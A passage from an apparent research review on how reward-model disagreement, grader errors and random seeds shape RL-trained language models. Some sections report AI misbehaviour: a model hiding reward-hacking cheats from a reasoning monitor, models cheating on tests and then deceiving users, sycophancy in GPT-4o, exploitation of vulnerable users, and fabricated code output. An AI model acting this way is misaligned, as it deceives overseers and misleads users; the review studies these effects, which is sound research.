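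Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the repaired rewards to train new policies with three seeds in simulations of traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin treatment. The new policies were close to optimal in all three simulations. Training for longer than during the repair gave the same or better results in traffic and pandemic control, but the insulin policy deteriorated with much longer training. They recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but good results with new seeds then don't show that a reward is safe to optimize further.

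Rewards learned entirely from comparisons were less stable. In one task, the agent had to water every tomato plant in a small grid, and the true reward was for the first visit to each plant. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward favored being at any plant, even one the agent had already watered. Both rewards favor routes that pass more plants, so both fit the comparisons. But the best policy under the learned reward is to stay at one plant forever.

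As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected more comparisons, the performance of policies trained on such rewards rose and fell repeatedly. They say this happened because "small changes in the reward function can cause large changes in policy performance". The tomato example supports their explanation, but the cause of each swing is less certain. In every round they added comparisons, restarted the reward network from new random weights and trained another policy, so several sources of chance changed at once.

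### Seeds and base models in newer reward models

The T5 reward models are small by current standards, but newer ones also vary more on close calls than their average accuracy suggests. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which introduces a method for collecting preference data efficiently, trained a reward model with five seeds and tested it on RewardBench 2. The spread of the overall score was only about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in one category it was 0.072. The paper interprets this as evidence that the ability to resolve subtle differences depends heavily on the random initialization.

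Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models from Google's Gemma-2B with identical data and settings. In their example of disagreement, the ten models gave widely varying scores to one factual answer about who created Superman. These scores alone don't show a disagreement that could affect a policy, because one reward model may score every answer to that prompt higher than another does. Showing such a disagreement requires at least two answers that the models rank differently or separate by different margins.

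A change of base model has a more systematic effect than a change of seed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* studies this by having reward models score every token in their vocabulary as a one-word answer. In earlier work that the paper builds on, one developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models, the choice between Gemma and Llama explained 27% of the variance in how differently the models ranked tokens.

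The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed early and then stayed roughly constant for the last two thirds of training. Removing most of the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more. In an exploratory test with a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, a gap remained even after 100,000.

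The original language models have the same leaning before any reward training. The researchers found the difference between "Love" and "Freedom" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models they compared, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. A difference this consistent is unlikely to come from the choice of random seed. Retraining on the same base model with several seeds would therefore miss this source of disagreement.

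One-word answers are a narrow test, however. The paper argues that a policy trained on these scores will use the highest-scoring words most often, but it doesn't train one. A policy's output would also depend on its starting model. If the policy and the reward model are built from the same model family, the KL penalty and the reward may favor the same words.

### Biases that reward models share

Reward models can also make the same mistakes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models built on Gemma and Llama but trained on the same preference data. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) became stronger while the rest stayed as similar as possible. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs of answers, with three judgments per pair.

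Across all five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the rate was above 50%, which is worse than chance. The reward models strongly favored lists, but people favored them about as often, and the conflict rate was only around 15%.

People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and the four reward models favored it slightly less often. The conflict rate for flattery was 40.6%, but a model that chose at random would have conflicted with people in about half the cases. The general-purpose language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges favored flattery more than people did, choosing the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of cases. Developers who replace human comparisons with such judges may therefore introduce a bias that these reward models lacked.

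The training data is part of the cause. When only one answer in a training pair used a list, people preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. The reward models apparently learned strong preferences from weak patterns in the data.

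Like the bias toward familiar text, these biases should return whenever developers retrain on the same data, so comparing seeds won't reveal them. Changing the data can help. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature, the average conflict rate fell to 32.5%. But the conflict rate for flattery rose to 44.4%, because the correction pushed the reward models' preference for flattery further below people's.

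### Sensitivity to wording

Even a single reward model may rank the same answers differently when the wording changes. *reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark from Meta, alters the inputs of reward models in ways that should not affect how the answers are ranked. Leading reward models lost substantial accuracy under minor changes, and some did much worse than random guessing.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the benchmark's 28 alterations, which include paraphrasing by a language model, converting text to speech and back, and changes specific to code, mathematics or safety prompts. Some may not preserve the meaning perfectly, so part of the lost accuracy may reflect damaged text. However, random damage alone would push accuracy toward chance, so accuracy well below chance means that the alterations systematically favored the worse answer.

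These errors affect a policy most when the KL penalty is too weak to keep it spread over many paraphrases, which would average the errors out. The policy can then concentrate on the phrasing its reward model favors, and another reward model may favor a different one. Training reward models to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the loss of accuracy on one set of difficult chat prompts.

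### From scores to behavior

Most of the evidence on newer reward models covers only their scores, not the policies that training on them would produce. This includes the seed comparison in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the study of inherited values and the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Banerjee and colleagues trained policies, but on the average score of their ten reward models, so their results can't show how ten separate policies would have differed. McKinney and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues obtained new policies from their rewards, but those policies weren't language models.

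The closest thing to a direct test again comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who trained assistant policies on five reward models that had the same preference data but different pretraining seeds. With three of the five, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to roughly 50%. Lists made up only about 8% of the answers in the preference data, and people had rejected them about as often as they had chosen them. The reward model's pretraining seed therefore appears to have affected how often the finished assistant used lists. But there was only one policy per reward model, and a second run on the same reward model might have produced a different share of lists.

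## What happens to a language model when its reward is changed or corrupted?

Xu ran the most direct test by training the same model with slightly different rewards. The model was a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that handles images and text. Xu first trained it on safety, human-values and general prompts, with a separate reward model for each type. For a second run, Xu slightly modified the safety reward model and kept the prompts, their proportions and the other two reward models the same.

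The two trained models scored differently on a range of safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training data. Xu describes the shifts as "significant and widespread". A third run used the original reward models but left out about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal, and this also changed the benchmark scores considerably.

Xu doesn't report how much the modification changed any score, so we can't compare the change with the reward gaps between competing answers. Xu also mentions no repeated runs of any of the three models. Two training frameworks produced comparable training curves and final performance, which suggests that the results weren't wholly erratic, but Xu gives no figures for that comparison. Some or all of the shift might therefore have appeared between two runs with identical rewards. In the third run, leaving out prompts also changes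 which of the remaining prompts share a training batch, so it acts partly like a new data order.

The KL penalty was too weak to rule out a large effect. At its weight of 0.001, a change of 0.005 in the scores can move the best policy by a total variation distance of up to 0.99. The training algorithm also rescaled the scores within each group of answers, so the penalty's effective strength varied from prompt to prompt. But the discontinuity theorem doesn't easily explain why human-values benchmarks also shifted. If the safety reward model scored only safety prompts, changing it would not change the best answers to other prompts. Any real effect on those answers probably came through the language model's weights, which all prompts share.

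Xu also discusses an OpenAI experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers penalized the model whenever a monitor detected signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model then solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor almost never detected the cheating that remained. Xu interprets this as a jump from open to hidden cheating, but acknowledges that the penalty may have been a large change. The penalty lowered the reward for open cheating but not for hidden cheating, so it did more than break a near-tie.

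### A thumbs-up signal in ChatGPT

OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users. The update combined a new reward signal from users' ratings with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI says it often tests many small changes separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates that model for launch.

Reward adjustments that look harmless separately can have a large effect together. Under the exponential tilting formula, extra reward for a kind of answer multiplies its odds. Suppose flattering answers make up 5% of a model's output, and each of three adjustments multiplies their odds by 2.5. One adjustment raises the share to 12%, but all three raise it to 45%. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI hasn't published the weights of its reward signals.

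OpenAI's tests of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update. It completed the rollout on a Friday and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

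OpenAI then changed its review process. It said it would:

- treat problems such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers look good;
- add tests for sycophancy;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model before its general release.

It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

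OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so the case shows that developers can badly misjudge how much a set of changes will affect a model's behavior. It doesn't show that a tiny change in reward was enough to cause the effect, because users can consistently rate agreeable answers higher and the new signal may have had a substantial weight.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied a similar incentive under controlled conditions. They trained 11 language models with three seeds each. The reward came from another language model, which predicted how satisfied a user would be. Half of the simulated users were easy to exploit, such as those who wanted an excuse to start smoking. A model could earn a high reward from these users either by encouraging them or by giving safe advice in a warmer or more personal way.

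The strategy the models learned depended on their size and the setting. When the model played a life coach, larger models exploited easily influenced users less, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. Larger models exploited them more when a general-purpose chatbot gave advice about risky actions (+0.81) and in political conversations (+0.72), where exploitation meant echoing the user's views. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to features such as the role assigned to the model and how explicitly the prompt indicated that the user was easy to influence. Their results show that when safe and harmful answers can both score highly, the reward alone doesn't determine which the model will give, though they didn't test a small change in reward.

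### How a reward for one personality spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less serious change in behavior with a better-documented cause. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of the word "goblin" in ChatgPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. Responses to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, these responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

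OpenAI had trained its models with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets its researchers examined, this reward tended to give answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher scores than other answers to the same tasks.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as creature words became more common in those answers during training, they also became more common in answers without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy answers to the others.

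Training data can reinforce a habit that a model learned from its reward. If a model has learned to mention goblins and developers use some of its text for supervised fine-tuning, the next model imitates that text and may mention goblins even more often, without any further reward for doing so. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

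OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to suppress these mentions.

This is good evidence that a reward with a consistent preference can spread a habit well beyond the prompts where the reward applies. But we can't tell whether the preference was small. The 76.2% figure shows the preference's direction in each dataset but doesn't measure its size, and OpenAI writes that it had unknowingly given "particularly high rewards" to creature metaphors. OpenAI also didn't report training an otherwise identical model without the Nerdy reward, so we don't know how much of the later increase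 came from the reward and how much from reused text.

### Training with an unreliable grader

Experiments with verifiable rewards show that models can tolerate a surprising number of grading errors, at least when the errors are random. This suggests that not every error in the reward sends training in a new direction.

A grader can accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarize its quality as

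J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

A grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.7. A perfect grader has J = 1, and one that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate has J = 0.

Suppose each grading error is an independent random event. A correct answer's expected reward is then the share of correct answers accepted, and a wrong answer's is the share of wrong answers accepted, so the expected rewards differ by J instead of 1. For GRPO without a KL penalty, Rad and colleagues derive an equation for p, the probability of a wrong answer. In its simplest form, with one correct and one wrong answer, it is

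dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p falls toward zero. If J is negative, p rises toward one. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect grader but ends in the same place, so noise affects the rate of learning and not its "fate".

The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, with five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

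| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning moved in the predicted direction. The claim about where training ends is less certain, because Rad and colleagues stopped after 1,410 steps, when the models with noisier graders were still behind. The two settings with J = 0.3 also produced different results, which suggests that false positives do more harm than false negatives.

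A KL penalty changes the prediction, because halving the expected reward difference has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the penalty weight β. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time and β is set so that the best policy solves it 90% of the time. Random errors with J = 0.5 halve the expected reward difference, so the best policy then solves the problem only 50% of the time, however long training lasts. Rad and colleagues likewise find that with a penalty, training settles at a point that depends on J.

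This partly explains why *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) concluded, more pessimistically, that noisy rewards lead to a strictly worse policy. Its experiments used a KL penalty, a fixed amount of training and no clipping, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders. In those experiments, random errors reduced accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model.

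Gupta and Joshi also describe a 2025 experiment by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards on a random share of questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of math problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% after training on clean rewards. At 50% the model learned nothing, as expected when J is zero. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, where J is still 0.4, so a positive J doesn't guarantee success with a real model.

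### How random errors cancel

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain this tolerance. If the grader reverses the rewards of a whole group, every adjusted reward in GRPO changes sign but not size, so the update is exactly the opposite of the correct one. If such reversals occur with probability p, the average update is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, which is 60% of its size at p = 0.2 and 40% at p = 0.3. The average update points in the right direction until p reaches one half, although clipping makes this relationship inexact.

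In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and drew new random grading errors each time a prompt came up. When they reversed the grades in up to 20% of groups, the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the score with a perfect grader. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% it fell substantially. These estimates come from three to six seeds per setting and only 90 test problems. At 20%, the uncertainty range runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

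The best score depended on the pattern of errors as well as their number. With 10% of rewards corrupted, reversing whole groups lowered it from 0.900 to 0.891. Reversing individual answers lowered it to 0.864, and reversing individual test results lowered it to 0.854, though each of these last two figures comes from only two seeds.

Rescaling is a likely reason for the difference. If all the answers in a group are correct, reversing the whole group gives them all a reward of 0, so they remain tied and the policy doesn't change. But if the grader rejects only one of them by mistake, that answer gets a large negative adjusted reward and the others get positive ones, so training pushes the policy away from a correct answer.

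### Random rewards and wrong labels

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo models trained with unrelated rewards improved little or got worse.

Later work casts doubt on whether the Qwen model had learned any mathematics from this training. It may have already seen the test problems. When shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore introduced new arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. On these problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement, random or wrong rewards produced at most small and unstable gains, and reversed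 rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that such training activates shortcuts for retrieving memorized answers.

Memorization may not fully explain the gains. Shao and colleagues attribute them to clipping, which can strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers replaced the question with random tokens, with or without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and found that training on random rewards had sharply different effects in the two cases. They suggest that a prompt can elicit useful behavior the model already has, which some random updates then reinforce.

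Wrong labels differ from random rewards because a wrong answer key rewards the same mistake every time. Shao and colleagues had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong labels came within 5% of one trained on correct labels. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked a random sample of 20 of those wrong labels and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form of the correct answer.

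After a fuller check, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the examples and trained the model on the remaining 12,769. Its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than after training on correct labels, and no better than after training with a reward for formatting alone. Smaller shares of wrong labels did less damage. With 10% of labels wrong, accuracy was 1.5 points lower.

Zhu and Kang found similar harm from ordinary human errors. Of 600 examples of translating questions into database queries, 62% contained mistakes, and models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. Zhu and Kang argue that these errors are more realistic than random reversals because most graders apply fixed rules and so repeat the same error whenever they see the same answer.

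But consistent errors don't always do serious damage. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. In most settings, performance stayed close to normal with up to 30% of labels wrong. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, but did worse on graph problems at 50%, as did Llama.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

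*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compared random and consistent errors in the same experiment. The researchers trained two small models on decimal arithmetic, where a program could always determine the true answer, and added different errors to the grader.

| Error in the grader | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Random rejection or acceptance | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
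| Rejects correct answers that use a common format | Slower learning; the model changes format |
| Rejects all answers in English | Much slower learning; one model switches to Chinese |
| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

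Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 85.6% with a perfect grader, 64.3% with a grader error triggered by "Certainly" and 0.6% with one triggered by "python". The models changed more than the one word in their answers. With "Certainly", they opened more politely and mostly kept reasoning correctly. With "python", they wrote code that they couldn't run and then made up its output.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues compared the true reward of answers containing a trigger phrase with that of the average answer. If the phrase was common at the start and usually appeared in better answers, accuracy stopped improving too early. If it was common but usually appeared in worse answers, accuracy collapsed. If it was rare and appeared in worse answers, it tended to disappear before the model could exploit it. They tested many three-token phrases but trained only one model for each.

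One of their experiments tested the effect of an error's direction separately from its frequency. When the grader accepted any answer within a certain distance above or below the truth, learning stopped early. They then halved the accepted range so that the grader accepted errors on only one side. This grader made fewer mistakes, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo3-7B. This is probably because accepting errors on both sides pulls the model in opposite directions, while accepting them on only one side consistently pushes it to overestimate or underestimate.

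When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect grader at every tenth step, models that would otherwise have stopped improving approached normal accuracy. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger phrase, because the faulty grader rewarded it and the perfect one did not penalize it.

An error may also be consistent but leave the model with nothing to learn. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) studied natural gaps in the unit tests for a set of Python problems. It reported that these gaps inflated the training reward but hardly affected accuracy on new problems, and that false positives (incorrect programs that passed the tests) didn't become more common over 800 steps. The incorrect programs that passed one problem's tests presumably had little in common with those that passed another's.

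Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from grading errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find and repeat them. The range of models tested is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### Errors that do no harm, or even help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) extend the question to learned rewards in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They classify an error as harmful, benign or beneficial by how it affects the growth of the true reward during training.

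Giving a bad answer the highest score is harmful because training will eventually favor that answer. Giving it a middling score can also do harm by holding the policy near that answer for a long time. An incorrect score below the policy's current average is usually harmless, unless the answer is one of the best, because training makes answers with such scores less common.

An error can also be benign because it affects only answers the model almost never gives. Shang and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ only on sufficiently rare answers, the policies trained on them stay within a chosen total variation distance throughout a training run of fixed length. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million answer dominates the best policy, but training may stop long before the model finds it. However, the guarantee requires the affected answers to be much rarer when training is longer. With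 a maximum score error of 1 and answer features of length 1, keeping the distance below 0.01 for one unit of training time requires those answers to have a starting probability below about one in a million. For two units, the probability must be below about one in 24 billion.

Less intuitively, errors in a reward model can also help training. In an earlier example, an answer with a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 60% at first increased its lead over one with a reward of 1.0 and a probability of 10%. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best answer is rare enough, the policy can stay near a fairly good one for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model in the example wrongly scored the fairly good answer at 0, only the best answer would have an above-average score, and the policy could move directly toward it.

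Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one. The model sometimes learned both faster when it was rewarded only for following both.

They also trained four language models with 13 reward models, repeating each combination three times. They adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore ranking errors that were likely to be benign. The adjusted measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better, but its correlation with that improvement remained below 0.4. The theory assumes a single prompt and exact gradients. Its result on beneficial errors also assumes that raising one answer's probability doesn't directly raise the probability of similar answers. They classify errors only by their effect on the true reward, so a benign error could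 still change a trait that the true reward doesn't measure.

### Do small biases add up while random errors cancel?

One way to reconcile these results is that independent errors average out over many samples, while a small consistent bias accumulates. Suppose each group of answers pushes the model one unit in the right direction, but a random error reverses the push 40% of the time. After 25 groups, the expected total is 5 units with a standard deviation of 4.9, so the model could easily have moved the wrong way. After 2,500 groups, the expected total is 500 units with a standard deviation of 49.

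Now suppose that two answers are equally good, each group pushes the model one unit toward one or the other at random, and the reward also has a slight bias worth 0.02 units per group. After 2,500 groups, the bias has contributed 50 units, the same as the standard deviation of the random pushes. After 250,000 groups, it has contributed 5,000 units, ten times the standard deviation. (In real training the pushes shrink as one answer takes over.)

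Egashira and colleagues' experiments support this most directly, especially the one where a grader with fewer but one-sided errors did more harm. Plesner and colleagues' results show random errors averaging out over a realistic training run. The goblins also fit the account, since a preference for creature words recurred across many datasets and the habit grew over several models.

This explanation doesn't cover every case. The gaps in the Python tests were consistent but didn't accumulate, and the model that couldn't answer in English switched to another language. A bias seems to develop only when a feature recurs across many prompts, already appears fairly often in the model's output, and earns more reward than the alternatives. Random errors don't always average out either, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under random reversals.

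The experiments with faulty graders also don't test a small change in scores, since each error changes a score by a full point. Fresh random errors leave all correct answers with the same expected reward, so a model's tolerance of them doesn't contradict the discontinuity theorem.

When two answers are equally good, there is no real difference in reward to outweigh random errors, so the policy can still drift toward either one. A faulty grader may prolong this drift. With a perfect grader, a group of four correct answers causes no update. If the grader wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers at random, 34% of such groups contain both accepted and rejected answers, and these groups push the model toward some correct answers and away from others. Most of the experiments with random errors measured only accuracy, which doesn't depend on which correct answers the model prefers.

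## How much do repeated training runs differ?

Researchers need to know how much runs differ by chance before they can tell whether a change in reward caused a change in behavior. To measure this, they have to repeat the training with the same setup and new random seeds, then compare the results, which takes a lot of computation. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), Zheng, Chambon and colleagues report that one run with a 32-billion-parameter model used 256 graphics processors for about 44 hours.

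### Small differences in task scores

Three studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards found that repeated runs had similar scores on the kind of task they were trained for. Zheng and colleagues trained models to solve competitive programming problems and varied how demanding the tests were. *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to improve machine-learning code using diagnostic tools. One of its rewards depended only on whether the final result was good enough. The other also gave credit for individual tool calls, based on how much more likely each call became when a copy of the model saw a correct solution. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on short Python problems and tested it on software, medical and financial tasks.

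| Study | Model size | Runs | What varied | Measure | Spread between runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 32 billion | 3 per reward | Seed | Programming problems solved | Standard deviation of 0.5 or less |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7 billion | 3 per reward | Seed | Programming problems solved | Standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Yu and colleagues | 35 billion | 3 per reward | Task order and sampled answers | Success on tasks like those in training | Standard deviation of 0.6 and 1.0 |
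| Yu and colleagues | 35 billion | 3 per reward | Task order and sampled answers | Success with new data sources or targets | Standard deviation of 1.0 for both rewards |
| Raoof and colleagues | 8 billion | 3 | Stopping step and learning rate | Average of the main benchmarks | Range of 1.6 |
| Raoof and colleagues | 8 billion | 3 | Stopping step and learning rate | Average of the other benchmarks | Range of 2.0 |

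Raoof and colleagues' three runs are near-repeats with slightly different settings. The runs' average scores differ less than their scores on single benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, they scored 13.5%, 8.6% and 12.4%.

Knowing how much near-repeats of a training run differ helps in judging other comparisons. Raoof and colleagues trained one model on each of eight sources of tasks, and the average scores ranged from 14.1% to 21.7%. The best source was 4.3 points ahead of the second, about twice the difference between near-repeats, so its lead is probably real. The other seven were within 3.3 points of each other, and a rerun could easily change their order.

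These studies probably underestimate how much a full repeat of the pipeline would vary. Within each comparison, every run started from the same supervised checkpoint, which leaves out any variation from earlier training. Runs with a verifiable reward also use no reward model, so they leave out the disagreement between reward models trained with different seeds. The choice of checkpoint can hide instability too. In Raoof and colleagues' main run, the average training reward peaked near 0.51 and later collapsed to about 0.13, but they used a checkpoint from before the collapse.

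### Larger differences in traits that the reward ignores

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. The model wrote out its reasoning before each decision. To measure how much the decision relied on that reasoning, they counted how often it changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway, and how often it changed when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler text. In the original model, filler changed 40.3% of decisions and cutting changed 27.7%. The difference, 0.126, is the dependence gap. A positive gap means that keeping the first half of the reasoning preserved more decisions than replacing the reasoning with filler.

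The model was trained with two rewards. The first was given only for correct decisions. The second added a 30% bonus to a correct decision if the model made a different decision when its reasoning was cut short.

| Reward | Dependence gap, seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 | 0.091 |
| Correct decisions plus bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 | 0.024 |

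With the first reward, the gap changed sign between seeds. Each result was statistically significant on its own, with a p-value of 0.0015 for the negative gap and 0.00000025 for the largest positive one. A researcher who had trained only with seed 2 would have concluded that rewarding accuracy made the model's first half of reasoning worse than filler at preserving its decisions, while training only with seed 3 would have led to the opposite conclusion. The gaps in the three runs with the first reward span 0.180, while the average gaps for the two rewards differ by only 0.056.

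Measurement noise doesn't explain the difference in spread between the two rewards. The reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.02 for each gap. That could account for nearly all the spread under the second reward, but the spread under the first is more than four times as large. We would expect this difference if a reward stabilizes the traits it scores while others drift, although the bonus and the dependence gap don't measure exactly the same thing. Six runs are too few to be sure that the true spreads differ. If they were equal and the gaps normally distributed, two groups of three would differ in spread at least this much about 13% of the time.

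Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose incorrect tests let it earn the reward by cheating. Runs that learned to cheat ended up cheating nearly 100% of the time. They also scored each model from 0 to 1 on a wider range of bad behavior that the reward did not cover, such as deceiving users and framing a colleague. Five runs that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Four others scored between 0.37 and 0.55, after starting from a version of the model already trained on synthetic documents that presented such cheating as acceptable.

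The widest range is still in Feng and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, where continuations of a single run differed greatly in how often their outputs included an admission of failure.

The effect of a reward can also be visible even when traits vary between seeds. Zheng and colleagues compared two groups of models, one trained only on tests with small inputs and the other on all tests. At 32 billion parameters, the groups solved 61.7% and 61.6% of problems, but they failed in different ways on hard problems.

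| Outcome on hard problems | Trained on small tests | Trained on all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Program exceeds the time or memory limit | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 8.7% ± 0.9 |
| Program crashes or gives a wrong answer | 37.5% ± 0.7 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over three seeds. Both differences between rewards are several times as large as the typical difference between seeds. In this case, changing the tests had a repeatable effect on behavior, but the effect was not visible in the overall score.

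### Repeated runs in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward and samples no answers during training, so its runs differ mainly because of the order of the examples and the random initial values of any new weights. We can't use its results to estimate how much reinforcement learning varies, but we can use them to test whether untrained traits vary more than trained ones.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two general-purpose datasets from which safety-related questions had been removed. They trained each combination with five seeds and tested the model after each of five passes through the data. Their harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfills. Fine-tuning raised this score substantially in every combination, but the size of the increase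 varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through one dataset, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

Some of that range is noise from the test. The models generated their answers with random sampling, which can add a standard deviation of up to 0.02 with 440 requests. At that level, five tests of one unchanged model could easily differ by 0.05. Fraser and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length, and the largest of 20 such ranges could reach nearly 0.08 without any difference in training. They also tested every model with random sampling turned off, which leaves the training seed as the only source of variation.

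Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found the opposite pattern. They fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, using the same recipe with three different random seeds. Average accuracy on a Greek reasoning test was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points. The model reasoned in Greek in all three runs, and its typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words.

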